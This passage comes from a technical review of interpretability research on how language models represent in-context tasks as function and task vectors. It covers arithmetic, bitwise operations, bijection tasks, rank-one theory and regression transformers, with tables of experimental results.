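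Hu and colleagues showed how the heads encode *k*, but not how the later layers do the addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) provide some evidence on that step in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They gave GPT-J ordinary sums with both numbers in the prompt. The heads that carry the sum appear only from layer 19 onwards and rely mainly on earlier multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). MLPs in the middle layers seem to do much of the adding. Todd and colleagues insert their function vectors into GPT-J at layer 9, early enough for those MLPs to use them.

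The heads gather *k* mostly from the outputs in the demonstrations. If one pair is "12 → 15" and the next is "30 → 37", the heads pick up a signal for 3 at "15" and a signal for 7 at "37", even though the two demonstrations have different values of *k*. When all the demonstrations share one *k*, the strengths of their signals tend to be negatively correlated. Hu and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which later demonstrations offset errors in the signals from earlier ones.

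Theory also gives a reason to expect a compact code for a family like this one. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed tasks that vary only along a few underlying coordinates, using simple regression methods as a stand-in for ICL. They predict that the recoverable information about the task lies in a low-dimensional subspace of the model's hidden states, but they do not claim that this subspace accounts for the whole mechanism.

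### The same task in other models

The result for "add *k*" holds in two smaller Llama models but is much weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B. The table compares demonstrations with three kinds of vector from Hu and colleagues' experiments: one in which only three heads carry *k*, one that sums all the heads their method selects, and one that sums heads chosen by Todd and colleagues' criterion.

| Model | Five demonstrations | Three heads | All selected heads | Older criterion |
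|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 87% | 79% | 85% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-instruct | 50% | 60% | 62% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 70% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 29% | 34% | 12% |

Qwen is the best of the four at the task itself, so its low scores with the vector don't come from poor arithmetic. Keeping the trained weights, instead of summing the selected heads, raised its score to 61%, still far below 91%.

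The Llama models represent every number below 100 as a single token, while Qwen splits numbers into digits. Hu and colleagues suspect that this is why two of Qwen's three main heads lack the periodic pattern and change abruptly when *k* passes 10 and 20. Splitting numbers may also make the task harder to trigger. To answer 47 + 5, Qwen has to write the 5 of 52 first, and that digit is 5 rather than 4 only because 7 + 5 exceeds 9. A task that takes one step in Llama may therefore involve a carry in Qwen.

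### Bitwise operations

In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) asked why task vectors work better for some tasks than for others. One of their two test sets uses six logical operations on pairs of five-digit binary numbers. For 10110 and 11010, AND gives 10010 (a 1 where both digits are 1), OR gives 11110 (a 1 where at least one is), and XOR gives 01100 (a 1 where exactly one is). NAND, NOR and XNOR flip each digit of these results. Each digit of the answer depends only on the two input digits in the same position, so there is no carrying. The model scores only if the whole answer is correct.

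The prompts for all six operations look alike, and the researchers measured how separable their hidden states are. They ran 100 prompts per operation through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the hidden state just before the answer. They then predicted each state's operation by a majority vote among the ten most similar states. The paper calls the share of correct predictions task decodability. They also included a dummy task whose answers were random digits, to show what the hidden states look like when there is no rule to find.

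With ten demonstrations, the states for AND and OR formed distinct clusters, while those for XOR and XNOR overlapped with those for the dummy task. Transplanting an average state from prompts where the model had identified the operation improved accuracy by up to about 14% for the well-separated tasks, which included AND and OR, but only by about 2% for XOR and XNOR. Tasks with better-separated states also tended to have higher few-shot accuracy, in this model and in four others with up to 70 billion parameters. Han and colleagues suggest that models encode AND and OR better because these operations are more common in language.

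Separability thus predicts success fairly well, but their further experiments show that it's only part of what a model needs. They trained either the first ten or the last ten layers on the tasks, and separately tried prompting to help the model identify the task. In the second test set, the tasks are to find the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence. The figures are averages over each set, with four demonstrations.

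| Llama-3.1-8B | Bitwise: separability | Bitwise: accuracy | Part of speech: separability | Part of speech: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.43 | 26.2% | 0.68 | 25.5% |
| First ten layers trained | 0.85 | 90.2% | 0.95 | 69.4% |
| Last ten layers trained | 0.43 | 66.3% | 0.68 | 33.9% |
| Prompting | 0.90 | 57.2% | 0.97 | 34.4% |

Training the last ten layers raised bitwise accuracy by 40 points without changing separability. Prompting made the part-of-speech tasks slightly more separable than training the first ten layers did, but produced only half the accuracy. A model's hidden states can evidently identify the task even when the model fails to perform it. Separability isn't always necessary for good performance, either. A small transformer that the team trained on several kinds of regression solved most of them even though their hidden states overlapped heavily, apparently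 because one algorithm worked for all of them.

### Carrying and other intermediate results

A function vector is the same for every query, so it cannot contain intermediate results such as whether a column carries.

Models form intermediate results when they do arithmetic. In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues isolated representations of partial sums in four open-weight models adding three numbers. In the three-digit addition examined in *InversionView* (2024), the model needs the carry to write the first digit of the answer. To begin the answer to 457 + 268 with a 7, it has to add the hundreds digits, 4 and 2, and the carry from the tens column. At the equals sign, one attention head supplies the hundreds digits and another supplies the tens digits.

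Small transformers can learn to carry digits almost perfectly. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), a three-layer model trained on twelve-digit numbers failed on only 2 additions and 10 subtractions per million. That accuracy came from training on arithmetic, so it doesn't show what demonstrations or a function vector can get a general language model to do.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) comes closest to testing carrying. It starts with demonstrations such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", in which every sum is one too high. In Gemma 2 9B, six attention heads supply the extra one. When the outputs of these heads were replaced with those from a prompt with ordinary sums, accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time.

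Ye and colleagues then turned to base-8 addition, which has no digits 8 or 9, so a column carries when it reaches eight. A model could solve these problems by adding in base 10 and correcting the result. In the examples below that need a carry, the correct answer is 2 more than the base-10 answer. They gave Gemma 100 prompts of each kind, with 32 demonstrations per prompt, and recorded which digits it changed from the base-10 answer.

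| Units digits add up to | Example | Base-10 answer | Base-8 answer | Prompts with the right digits changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 (no change) | 93 of 100 |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 (both digits) | 16 of 100 |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 (units digit) | 14 of 100 |

The model mostly gave the base-10 answer whether or not it was right. Average accuracy can hide this failure because 36 of the 64 possible pairs of units digits add up to 7 or less. A model that always gave the base-10 answer would still get more than half the problems right, as long as the answers stay within two digits.

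When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the same six heads, Gemma made no corrections on any of the 300 prompts, so these heads are responsible for the few it normally makes. They conclude that the model can learn "add 2" from the demonstrations but struggles to learn when to apply it.

The position of such heads may be part of the reason. In Llama 2 7B, the corresponding heads are in layers 29 to 31 of 32, and none of them is among Todd and colleagues' function-vector heads, which all come before layer 20. Heads that act so late leave few layers for computing whether a column carries. The three main heads for "add *k*" in Llama-3-8B-instruct are earlier, in layers 13 and 15, with half the model's layers after them.

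### When the model itself fails

Function vectors do poorly on both base-8 addition and Qwen's "add *k*", but for different reasons. In base-8 addition, Gemma rarely carries correctly even with 32 demonstrations, so a vector built from those prompts has little ability to transfer. Qwen can do "add *k*", scoring 91% with five demonstrations, but it scores only 34% with the summed heads, so the vector fails to convey the task. XOR and XNOR are closer to the base-8 case. Llama-3.1-8B generally does badly on them even with demonstrations, so the small gain from a transplant is not evidence that a well-learned XOR would lack a vector.

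Recovery can't distinguish these cases without the raw scores, and neither can accuracies that leave out the queries the model gets wrong with demonstrations.

A model with low few-shot accuracy may be able to perform a task but fail to work out the rule from the demonstrations. Prompting more than doubled Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the bitwise tasks, so the unchanged model could carry out some operations that it had not identified. Llama-3.2-3B scored 64% on "add *k*" with five demonstrations, but 95% when Hu and colleagues multiplied one head's contribution to the vector by five and held the other heads at their all-*k* averages. They chose the multiplier that gave the best accuracy, which inflates the result somewhat, but a model that could not add would not reach 95% with any multiplier.

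Dong, Hu, Han, Ye and their colleagues did not test sorting or counting, and Ye and colleagues did not transplant a vector for base-8 addition. A fair test of a longer procedure would need one that the model performs reliably when given demonstrations, and Gemma does not perform base-8 addition reliably even when given them.

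## Why does one vector fail when a task runs in both directions?

A model can have a good vector for a task and another for the reverse task, yet none that works for the two combined. In LLaMA 7B, Dong and colleagues transplanted one vector that turned lowercase letters into capitals 91% of the time and another that turned capitals into lowercase 99% of the time. They then mixed both directions in one prompt, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". The model made no mistakes when given ten such demonstrations, but it was right only 55% of the time with a vector taken from these mixed prompts.

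They call this a bijection task. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, so it can be reversed, and the task mixes the mapping with its inverse. Every input still has exactly one correct answer. A model that recognises "D" as a capital letter has enough information to choose the direction.

### Eight mixed tasks in LLaMA 7B

Each cell in the table below gives accuracy with demonstrations, then accuracy with the vector. The last column shows the accuracy a vector would have if it always worked in one direction, which is half the better one-way vector accuracy, assuming half the queries come from each side.

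| Task | One way | Back | Mixed | Always one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% | 50% |
| English to French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% | 42% |
| English to Italian | 84% / 78% | 82% / 74% | 70% / 47% | 39% |
| English to Spanish | 92% / 88% | 89% / 75% | 64% / 43% | 44% |
| Present to "-ing" form | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% | 49% |
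| Present to past tense | 98% / 91% | 99% / 96% | 52% / 33% | 48% |
| Present to past participle | 82% / 82% | 94% / 65% | 55% / 33% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% | 45% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% / 98% | – |
| Antonyms | 89% / 83% | – | 83% / 73% | – |

On the first eight tasks, a model that can perform both mappings but doesn't use the query to choose between them would be expected to score about 50%. Dong and colleagues call this the random level and describe the vector's results as near-random, but a model that answered with random words would score close to zero. The mixed vectors averaged 42% on these tasks, while a one-way vector applied to every query would have scored about 45%, so the mixed vectors were no more useful than a vector for one direction.

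A combined score can't show whether the vector pushed the model in the same direction on every query. For letters, however, Dong and colleagues report that the model gave the correct letter but failed to distinguish upper from lower case.

Among the eight tasks, switching case is the clearest failure for the vector, because LLaMA 7B does it perfectly from demonstrations. The "-ing" task comes next, with 80% accuracy from demonstrations and 41% from the vector. The mixed French, past-tense and past-participle tasks are much weaker evidence that the vector fails. The model got only 52% to 55% of these right even with ten demonstrations, so the vector had little to capture.

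The one-way results also show that the model can carry out each half of the task with a vector. Choosing the right one-way vector for each query from outside the model would give about 95% accuracy on switching case. The average over the eight tasks would be about 85%, well above the 69% the model reached with mixed demonstrations.

### Results by type of task in LLaMA 13B

The same weakness appears in a larger model. Dong and colleagues compared bijection tasks with four other types of task in LLaMA 13B, this time measuring the few-shot score with four demonstrations. The last column is calculated from the other three.

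| Type of task | Bare query | With the vector | Four demonstrations | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 6.9% | 68.8% | 84.8% | 0.79 |
| Algorithmic | 15.6% | 86.2% | 88.1% | 0.97 |
| Translation | 7.0% | 73.5% | 83.3% | 0.87 |
| Linguistic | 12.4% | 85.2% | 88.9% | 0.95 |
| Bijection | 8.3% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 0.72 |

In Pythia 12B, accuracy on bijection tasks was 42.3% with the vector and 57.9% with four demonstrations.

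Recovery understates the vector's failure on bijection tasks. It is 0.72 for these tasks, not far below the 0.79 for knowledge tasks, where the vector clearly works. But because the bare query scores so low, a vector that applied the same direction to every query and scored 45% would already have a recovery of 0.62. For mixed tasks, such a one-way vector is a better baseline than the bare query.

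Dong and colleagues also tried inserting several vectors at once. In prompts with a few demonstrations, they replaced the hidden state of every arrow, not just the last one, with a task vector made from separate demonstrations. On bijection tasks in LLaMA 13B, four demonstrations alone gave 67.2%, adding a vector at the last arrow gave 70.4%, and adding vectors at all five arrows gave 72.5%. In Pythia 12B, going from one vector to five added about one point, no more than the variation between repeated trials.

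The prompts still contained real demonstrations in both directions, so these gains don't show that a few vectors can represent a bijection task. Dong and colleagues argue that the gains were small because only the last arrow can draw on the whole prompt, so what happens there largely determines which task the model performs.

### The task vector as a single demonstration

Dong and colleagues designed the bijection tasks to test their conjecture that a task vector acts as a single demonstration, which the model forms as a weighted sum of the demonstrations in the original prompt. For "hot → cold, up → down, day → night", the vector would represent one blended pair whose input mixes "hot", "up" and "day" and whose answer mixes "cold", "down" and "night".

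The mathematics behind this comes from a much simpler problem than language. Inputs and answers are vectors of *d* numbers, and a task is a matrix *W* that turns each input into its answer, *y* = *Wx*. The models are linear transformers, which have attention but lack its usual nonlinear step and have no multilayer perceptrons. In the standard version of this problem, the best single layer predicts the answer to a new input *x* as follows, up to a constant factor:

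$$\hat y = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x) = Y X^\top x$$

The columns of *X* and *Y* are the inputs and answers of the demonstrations. The layer gives more weight to an answer $y_i$ when its input $x_i$ resembles the query. In effect, it estimates *W* by the matrix $YX^\top$.

Dong and colleagues then added an arrow token between each input and its answer, with zeros as its starting value. They proved that the training loss has solutions, in the sense of points where its gradient all but vanishes, at which every arrow collects a weighted sum of the demonstrations. Small linear transformers that they trained developed the same structure. If β is the list of weights for the last arrow, its hidden state contains the blended input *Xβ* and the blended answer *Yβ*. After a transplant into a zero-shot prompt, this is the only demonstration the model has, and the estimated matrix becomes

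$$W = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top$$

Real language models provide good evidence that the vector is roughly a sum of contributions from the demonstrations. Dong and colleagues estimated how much each link between tokens mattered for the prediction. They found that the final arrow drew on the answers of all the demonstrations just before the layer where transplants work best. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* recorded a separate function vector for each demonstration by letting the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors, with the same weights for every prompt, closely matched the vector from the full prompt. Their average cosine similarity was at least 0.925, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Inserting the sum into zero-shot prompts also preserved most of the original vector's effect.

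The evidence that this sum behaves like a demonstration is weaker. In linear transformers, the transplanted vector performed about as well as one real demonstration, but Dong and colleagues tested this only on tasks whose matrix had the simple form the theory allows. In LLaMA 13B, the two scored almost the same on knowledge tasks, but on linguistic tasks the vector scored 85.2% and one demonstration only 56.2%. If the vector is a demonstration, it must often be far more informative than any single pair of words.

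The version published in 2026 renames the conjecture "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations", and its abstract describes the task vector as a demonstration distilled from the original ones. The abstract no longer mentions linear combinations, but it still predicts that task vectors will fail on high-rank mappings.

### Why a rank-one matrix can't swap two vectors

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. The matrix $(Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top$ has rank one, because multiplying it by any query *x* gives the vector *Yβ* times the number $(X\beta)\cdot x$. The query can therefore change only the output's length and sign.

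Dong and colleagues prove that such a matrix cannot take *x* to *y* and *y* back to *x*, except in two special cases. The proof is short. Write the matrix as $W = ab^\top$, and let *x* and *y* be nonzero vectors with *y* = *Wx* and *x* = *Wy*. Then

$$y = a\,(b\cdot x), \qquad x = a\,(b\cdot y)$$

Both vectors are multiples of *a*, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Applying *W* once more gives

$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$$

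Hence $c^2 = 1$, so *y* is either *x* or −*x*. Conversely, if *y* = *x*, the matrix $xx^\top/\|x\|^2$ maps *x* to *y* and *y* to *x*, and if *y* = −*x*, its negative does.

The two special cases seem to match the two exceptions in the experiment. Copying a letter is the case *y* = *x*, and the vector scored 98% on it. Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as the case *y* = −*x*, and the vector scored 73% on them, compared with 83% with demonstrations. Switching between upper and lower case, or between English and French, fits neither equation, and the vector failed on these tasks.

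### The argument rules out too much

The proof concerns one pair of vectors, but every task in the experiment has many pairs. A rank-one matrix that copies "A" sends every input to a multiple of the vector for "A", so it can also copy "B" only if the vector for "B" lies on the same line. If the letters point in different directions, a rank-one matrix cannot copy the alphabet, yet the function vector did so almost perfectly. Similarly, even if "sad" were exactly the negative of "happy" and "cold" the negative of "hot", a rank-one matrix could handle both pairs of antonyms only if all four words lay on one line.

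If the rank-one limit applied literally to language models, tasks that run in one direction would be impossible too, and most of the successful transplants in the literature could not have happened. Suppose a model scores each possible answer by comparing it with the output vector. If that vector is always *Yβ* times some number, the ranking of the answers depends only on the number's sign, so at most two different words can ever come first, leaving aside ties. A rank-one translator could therefore produce only two French words, yet the English-to-French vector in LLaMA 7B was right 84% of the time. The next-item vectors discussed earlier would also need seven different answers for the days of the week.

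Dong and colleagues' formula also allows the model to replace *x* with nonlinear features of *x*, but this doesn't solve the problem. These features change only the number that multiplies *Yβ*, so the output is still a multiple of *Yβ*. More layers of the same linear kind don't help either, because they can only recombine answers already in the prompt, and after a transplant there is only one.

A more promising reply is that the vector only has to indicate that the task is translation. A real model has learned many French words in training, and its multilayer perceptrons can then retrieve the right one. This fits the earlier evidence that later layers do much of the computation, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out interactions between deeper layers. The linear formula would then describe how the model forms the vector and perhaps how it sets a few features of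 the answer, while the rest of the network supplies the answer.

This reply accounts for the one-way tasks, but it also removes the reason to expect the mixed tasks to fail. Suppose the rest of the model supplies the letter and the vector only has to control its case, which the model represents as +1 for lower and −1 for upper. To switch case, the model has to multiply this number by −1. That is a rank-one operation, the special case *y* = −*x* that the proof permits, so a theory that lets one vector capitalise all 26 letters also lets one vector switch their case.

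We can keep part of the theory by basing it on blending instead of rank. In a prompt with five lowercase and five uppercase inputs, the case values of the inputs are five +1s and five −1s. With equal weights, these values sum to zero, as do the case values of the answers. The blended demonstration therefore has no case and no longer shows that lowercase inputs went with uppercase answers. With unequal weights, the sums would not be exactly zero. Dong and colleagues found that later demonstrations influence the vector more than earlier ones, so some trace of the pattern should usually remain. This version explains the failure without ruling out one-way tasks, but it is a different argument from the one about rank, and nobody seems to have tested it.

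Yang et al. (2026), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained task vectors directly instead of copying them from a prompt, and they report that a vector's effect passes through the later layers in a largely linear way. The effect can't be both purely linear and the same for every query, because it would then be a fixed shift, which the days-of-the-week example rules out. Still, if most of the effect is linear, it is harder to appeal to nonlinearity in general, and defenders of the rank-one theory need to say which nonlinear step makes translation work and why the same step doesn't work for switching case.

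### Does the vector lack a rule for choosing the direction?

A rival explanation is that the vector encodes one or both mappings but not the rule for choosing between them. Given the input "D", the model has to detect that the letter is a capital and then apply the lowercase mapping. Later layers cannot make that choice using a vector that encodes only the uppercase mapping or a mixture of the two.

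The scores fit this explanation well. The model mostly found the right letter but got the case wrong, and its average score was close to what it would get by always applying the same direction, whatever the input. The two exceptions, copying and finding an opposite, also fit because neither involves a choice of direction. For example, "give the opposite" is the right instruction for both "happy" and "sad". This explanation holds whatever the geometry of antonyms, whereas the rank-one account is only valid if they have opposite vectors.

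The additive structure of function vectors suggests how the rule "switch the case" could be lost. If each demonstration contributes its own small task vector, then "a → A" contributes something like "make it upper case" and "B → b" something like "make it lower case". Adding the two gives a blend of both instructions, not an instruction to switch case. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar effect. Setting part of a transformer's hidden state to a weighted mixture of task vectors moved the model's predictions towards the same mixture of the tasks' predictions. A mixture of "upper" and "lower" would therefore make the model uncertain about the case, whatever the query.

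This can't be the whole explanation, because demonstrations in a prompt aren't independent of each other. After "a → A", the model can infer a switching rule from "B → b", and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* confirms that models adjust how they use each demonstration based on earlier ones. A vector could also, in principle, encode "switch the case". The instruction is as short as "give the opposite", and later layers can clearly make a constant vector's effect depend on the query. The claim is only that LLaMA's vectors, as Dong and colleagues extracted them, don't seem to contain such an instruction.

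Another possibility is that the hidden state encodes the direction needed for its own query instead of the rule. The model may already have computed that direction by the layer at which researchers copy the state. Inserting the vector into another prompt would then transfer a direction computed for a different letter.

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, found this kind of pattern in a different task. Their prompts stated a rule, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and added eight demonstrations. They copied the last token's hidden state from one prompt to another, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the result depended sharply on the layer:

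- At layers 20 to 22, a state from a prompt whose number failed the test made the model switch from "dog" to "cat" nearly every time. A state from a prompt with the opposite rule, but whose number passed the test, left the answer unchanged.
- From layer 23 on, the copied state carried the answer word itself, whichever rule had produced it.

At layers 20 to 22, the state carried the verdict on its own query, and copying it did not transfer the rule that links verdicts to answers. The researchers found the same stage in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B and in six languages, though one of the 18 model-language combinations was borderline.

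They also looked for a general switch between the two outcomes. In each model, they found a set of directions in the hidden state that swapped "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly but had practically no effect on the answers "fox" and "owl". In Gemma 3 4B, a set trained on two pairs at once also failed on "fox" and "owl". If models have no reusable mechanism for choosing between outcomes, a compact vector may have no such mechanism to activate.

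These experiments support the rival explanation only indirectly. They did not include bijection tasks or transplants into zero-shot prompts, and their prompts stated the rule in words. The layers that carried the verdict were about 60% of the way through the model. Researchers often insert task and function vectors at earlier layers, where the verdict might not yet have reached the last token.

The capitalisation tasks in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* give more direct evidence that the query can affect the vector. Some demonstrations in these prompts were ambiguous because they fitted more than one task. When the researchers replaced the information coming from the query, the function-vector heads attended to different demonstrations, and the resulting vectors worked less well. In most of the other ambiguous tasks, the demonstrations had more influence than the query. So a vector for letter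 case may contain more about the query in its source prompt than the usual description of task vectors suggests.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The easiest test would use the transplants that Dong and colleagues have already done and report the results separately by direction. Each transplant involves two queries, the one at the end of the source prompt and the one the model has to answer after the transplant. If the vector contains a decision about its source query, then vectors from prompts ending in "d" should make the model answer in upper case, and vectors from prompts ending in "D" should make it answer in lower case. Under their theory, the source query should make no difference, because the optimal weights in their model exclude it from the blended demonstration.

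Changing the balance of the demonstrations would test whether the case values cancel out. With eight demonstrations from lower to upper case and two from upper to lower, the case values no longer sum to zero, so a vector that acts through the blended pair should begin to switch case correctly in both directions. If the vector is only a mixture of two instructions, it should instead produce capitals more often, even when the query is already in upper case.

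New tasks could separate the rank-one account from the missing-choice account more directly. Naming a person's spouse runs in both directions, but one instruction covers every query. The vectors for two spouses are presumably neither identical nor opposite, so a single function vector should fail under the rank-one account and succeed under the missing-choice account. A second task could mix plurals of nouns with past tenses of verbs, as in "teacher → teachers, bring → brought". No answer is the input to another question, so the rank-one proof about swapping two vectors doesn't apply. But the model has to choose between two operations, so the function vector should fail if choosing is the problem. Both tests require a model that does the task well with demonstrations.

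Letting the vector depend on the query would be less informative. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a method that computes the vector from both the query and the demonstrations. Such a vector might well solve the mixed tasks, but both accounts would predict this. On the rank-one account, each query would get its own matrix, and on the missing-choice account, the method would make the choice before inserting the vector. The vector would also no longer be compact.

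Ordinary transplant scores do not resolve the question either. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that earlier work on task and function vectors does not by itself distinguish a fixed task direction from an operation that depends on the input. No other team appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of the bijection test, so the evidence for this failure comes from one group's experiments on LLaMA and Pythia models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It is also unknown whether a better extraction method could make a single vector work for the mixed tasks.

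## Does a compact vector form for a rule the model did not already know?

In most of the tasks so far, the demonstrations only had to indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use. LLaMA could already translate "dog" into French, and the demonstrations indicated that French was the language wanted. But a prompt can also set up a rule that is new to the model, such as "0" for a favourable film review and "1" for an unfavourable one, and then the demonstrations have to supply the rule itself.

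### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these two uses of demonstrations task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model infers the task from the kinds of inputs and answers in the prompt and then relies on what it learned in training. It makes no difference which answer goes with which input:

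$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The prediction for a new input *x* depends on the demonstration pairs on the left side, but only on separate lists of inputs and answers on the right. The two sides differ in task learning because the model learns a new mapping from the pairs.

The team measured each ability by changing the labels in 16 classification datasets on topics such as sentiment, toxicity and whether one sentence follows from another.

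| Setting | Labels in the demonstrations | Label for a favourable review | Ability measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | correct | "positive" | both |
| Random | real labels, assigned by chance | "positive" or "negative" | recognition |
| Abstract | arbitrary symbols, consistent within a prompt | "0" in some prompts, "1" in others | learning |

The abstract prompts also left out any description of the task. The researchers drew a new assignment of symbols for every prompt because they found that even "0" has a bias towards "negative".

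The experiments covered GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat across model sizes and numbers of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model already beat guessing by about ten points, and the smallest OPT model by about five. With abstract labels, extra demonstrations barely changed accuracy in small models but raised it steeply in large ones. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the correct labels. LLaMA 65B also improved, but didn't catch up.

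*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang et al., 2024) reports that task recognition and task learning compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

Pan and colleagues' definition of recognition is too narrow for function vectors. The inputs "hot, up, day" and the outputs "cold, down, night" fit several familiar tasks, and only the pairs show that the task is antonyms. A model can therefore need the pairs just to choose a task it already knows. GPT-J answered queries correctly when the pairs were intact, but scored only 39.1% on the same queries with Todd and colleagues' shuffled prompts, which resemble the random setting.

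For this reason, "recognition" below means choosing a known task, with or without help from the pairs. The boundary remains blurred because even in the abstract setting only the labels are new, and the model can already distinguish good reviews from bad ones. Accuracy also rose faster for sentiment than for the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues accept that a model might handle abstract labels by relating them to concepts from its training, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

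### What a trigger can supply

If a function vector only triggers a procedure already in the later layers, it should help when the model recognizes a task it knows but fail when the model must learn a new rule, because the later layers have no procedure for that rule.

A vector has enough room to store a new rule such as a secret code that rearranges the alphabet. There are 26! possible codes, about 4 × 10²⁶, so 89 bits are enough to identify one, and a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold far more than that. But to apply the code, some later layer would have to look up the query letter in the vector and return its replacement. Ordinary training may never produce such a layer, because in an ordinary prompt the attention heads can look the letter up in the demonstrations.

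Many rules fall between a task the model already knows and an entirely new one. For "add *k*", the model can already add and only needs to get *k* from the prompt. Hu and colleagues' vectors carried *k* well in Llama-3-8B-instruct, although there is no evidence that the model had a separate ability for each of the thirty values. We therefore expect a compact vector when the demonstrations fill in a few numbers in a familiar procedure, but not when the procedure itself is new.

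### New regression weights in small transformers

Regression offers a cleaner test of this prediction, because the experimenter decides which family of functions the model knows. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on prompts in which every answer is a weighted sum of the input's six numbers:

$$y = w \cdot x$$

Each prompt has its own weights *w*. After 76.8 million training prompts, the model has learned the family well, but it still has to infer the six weights from each prompt's demonstrations.

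Every prompt begins with a placeholder token. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last demonstration's answer into the placeholder's position in a prompt with only a new input. The copied state came from before any query, so it could not contain the new input. After the transplant, a three-layer model had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing without any information about the task. The error was somewhat lower when the demonstrations were in the prompt.

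One might suspect that this is only recognition, because the weights come from six clusters. Cluster *i* centres on the vector with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere, and the model could simply identify the cluster. For inputs with independent standard normal coordinates, predicting with estimated weights $\hat w$ gives an expected squared error of $\|w - \hat w\|^2$. If each weight has standard deviation σ around its cluster's centre, then

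$$\text{error knowing only the cluster} = 6\sigma^2, \qquad \text{error knowing nothing} = 6\sigma^2 + \tfrac{5}{6}$$

The paper gives a variance of 1/4, which makes these errors 1.5 and 2.3. The reported guessing level of 1.2 fits a standard deviation of 1/4 better, which would make the errors 0.375 and 1.2. In both cases, an error of 0.25 is lower than knowing the cluster alone would allow, so the vector must carry some of the newly inferred weights.

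This success depended on the set-up. When the researchers put an extra token between input and answer, as in Hendel and colleagues' arrow format, they found no task vector. They suspect that the arrow helps language models because it has a meaning from pre-training, while in a small regression model it is only a placeholder. Vectors were strongest in models with three to five layers and inputs of four to seven numbers. They were clearest around the point where extra demonstrations stopped reducing the error. With five-number inputs and four layers, this happened at about the fourth demonstration, after which the task information became more dispersed.

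In eight-layer models with ordinary training, transplants did little better than guessing, even on a discrete task with only nine possible rules. These rules had the form *ax* + *b* modulo 1,000, and all of them had appeared many times in training. A failed transplant therefore doesn't indicate that a rule is new to the model.

Yang and colleagues describe the vectors from ordinary training as weak and entangled with information from the inputs. They suggest that a deeper model can approximate the best-fitting weights directly in one pass, so it relies less on a stored summary of the task. The training objective also doesn't push the model to form a clean summary, because it rewards correct answers, and later tokens can attend to the demonstrations as long as they remain in the prompt.

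To change this, the team added a second term to the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{i} \Big[ \ell\big(M_\theta(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M_\theta([z, x_{\text{test}}];\, \tau_i),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss for a prompt $P_i$ with *i* demonstrations. The second term trains the model on the transplant test itself. The researchers take the hidden state $\tau_i$ after demonstration *i* at a chosen layer, transplant it to the placeholder *z*, and penalise the model for a wrong answer to an unrelated input.

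With this auxiliary loss, transplants in the eight-layer models worked almost as well as demonstrations, as long as the chosen layer was in the middle or later part of the model. Performance with demonstrations stayed about the same. In the nine-rule task, the new models also performed much better when the rule changed partway through a prompt. So a transformer can put newly inferred weights into one vector and use them, but ordinary training doesn't reliably teach it to.

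### Weighted heads for regression

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, tested function vectors on regression. They used a GPT-2 trained from scratch, with 9.5 million parameters, 12 layers and 96 heads. Each input had 20 numbers, and the functions were linear, linear with only three non-zero weights, or small two-layer neural networks.

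Their test keeps the demonstrations in the prompt but disrupts the model's ability to use them. They trained the models on prompts with at most 41 demonstrations, or 101 for the neural networks, and then tested them on prompts with up to 101 or 201. The model represents each position in the prompt by a learned vector, and training did not update the vectors for the later positions, so predictions there become less accurate. A good task vector should restore the accuracy. The team rejected Todd and colleagues' method of shuffling the outputs because a model trained only on linear functions would still treat the shuffled pairs as examples of one.

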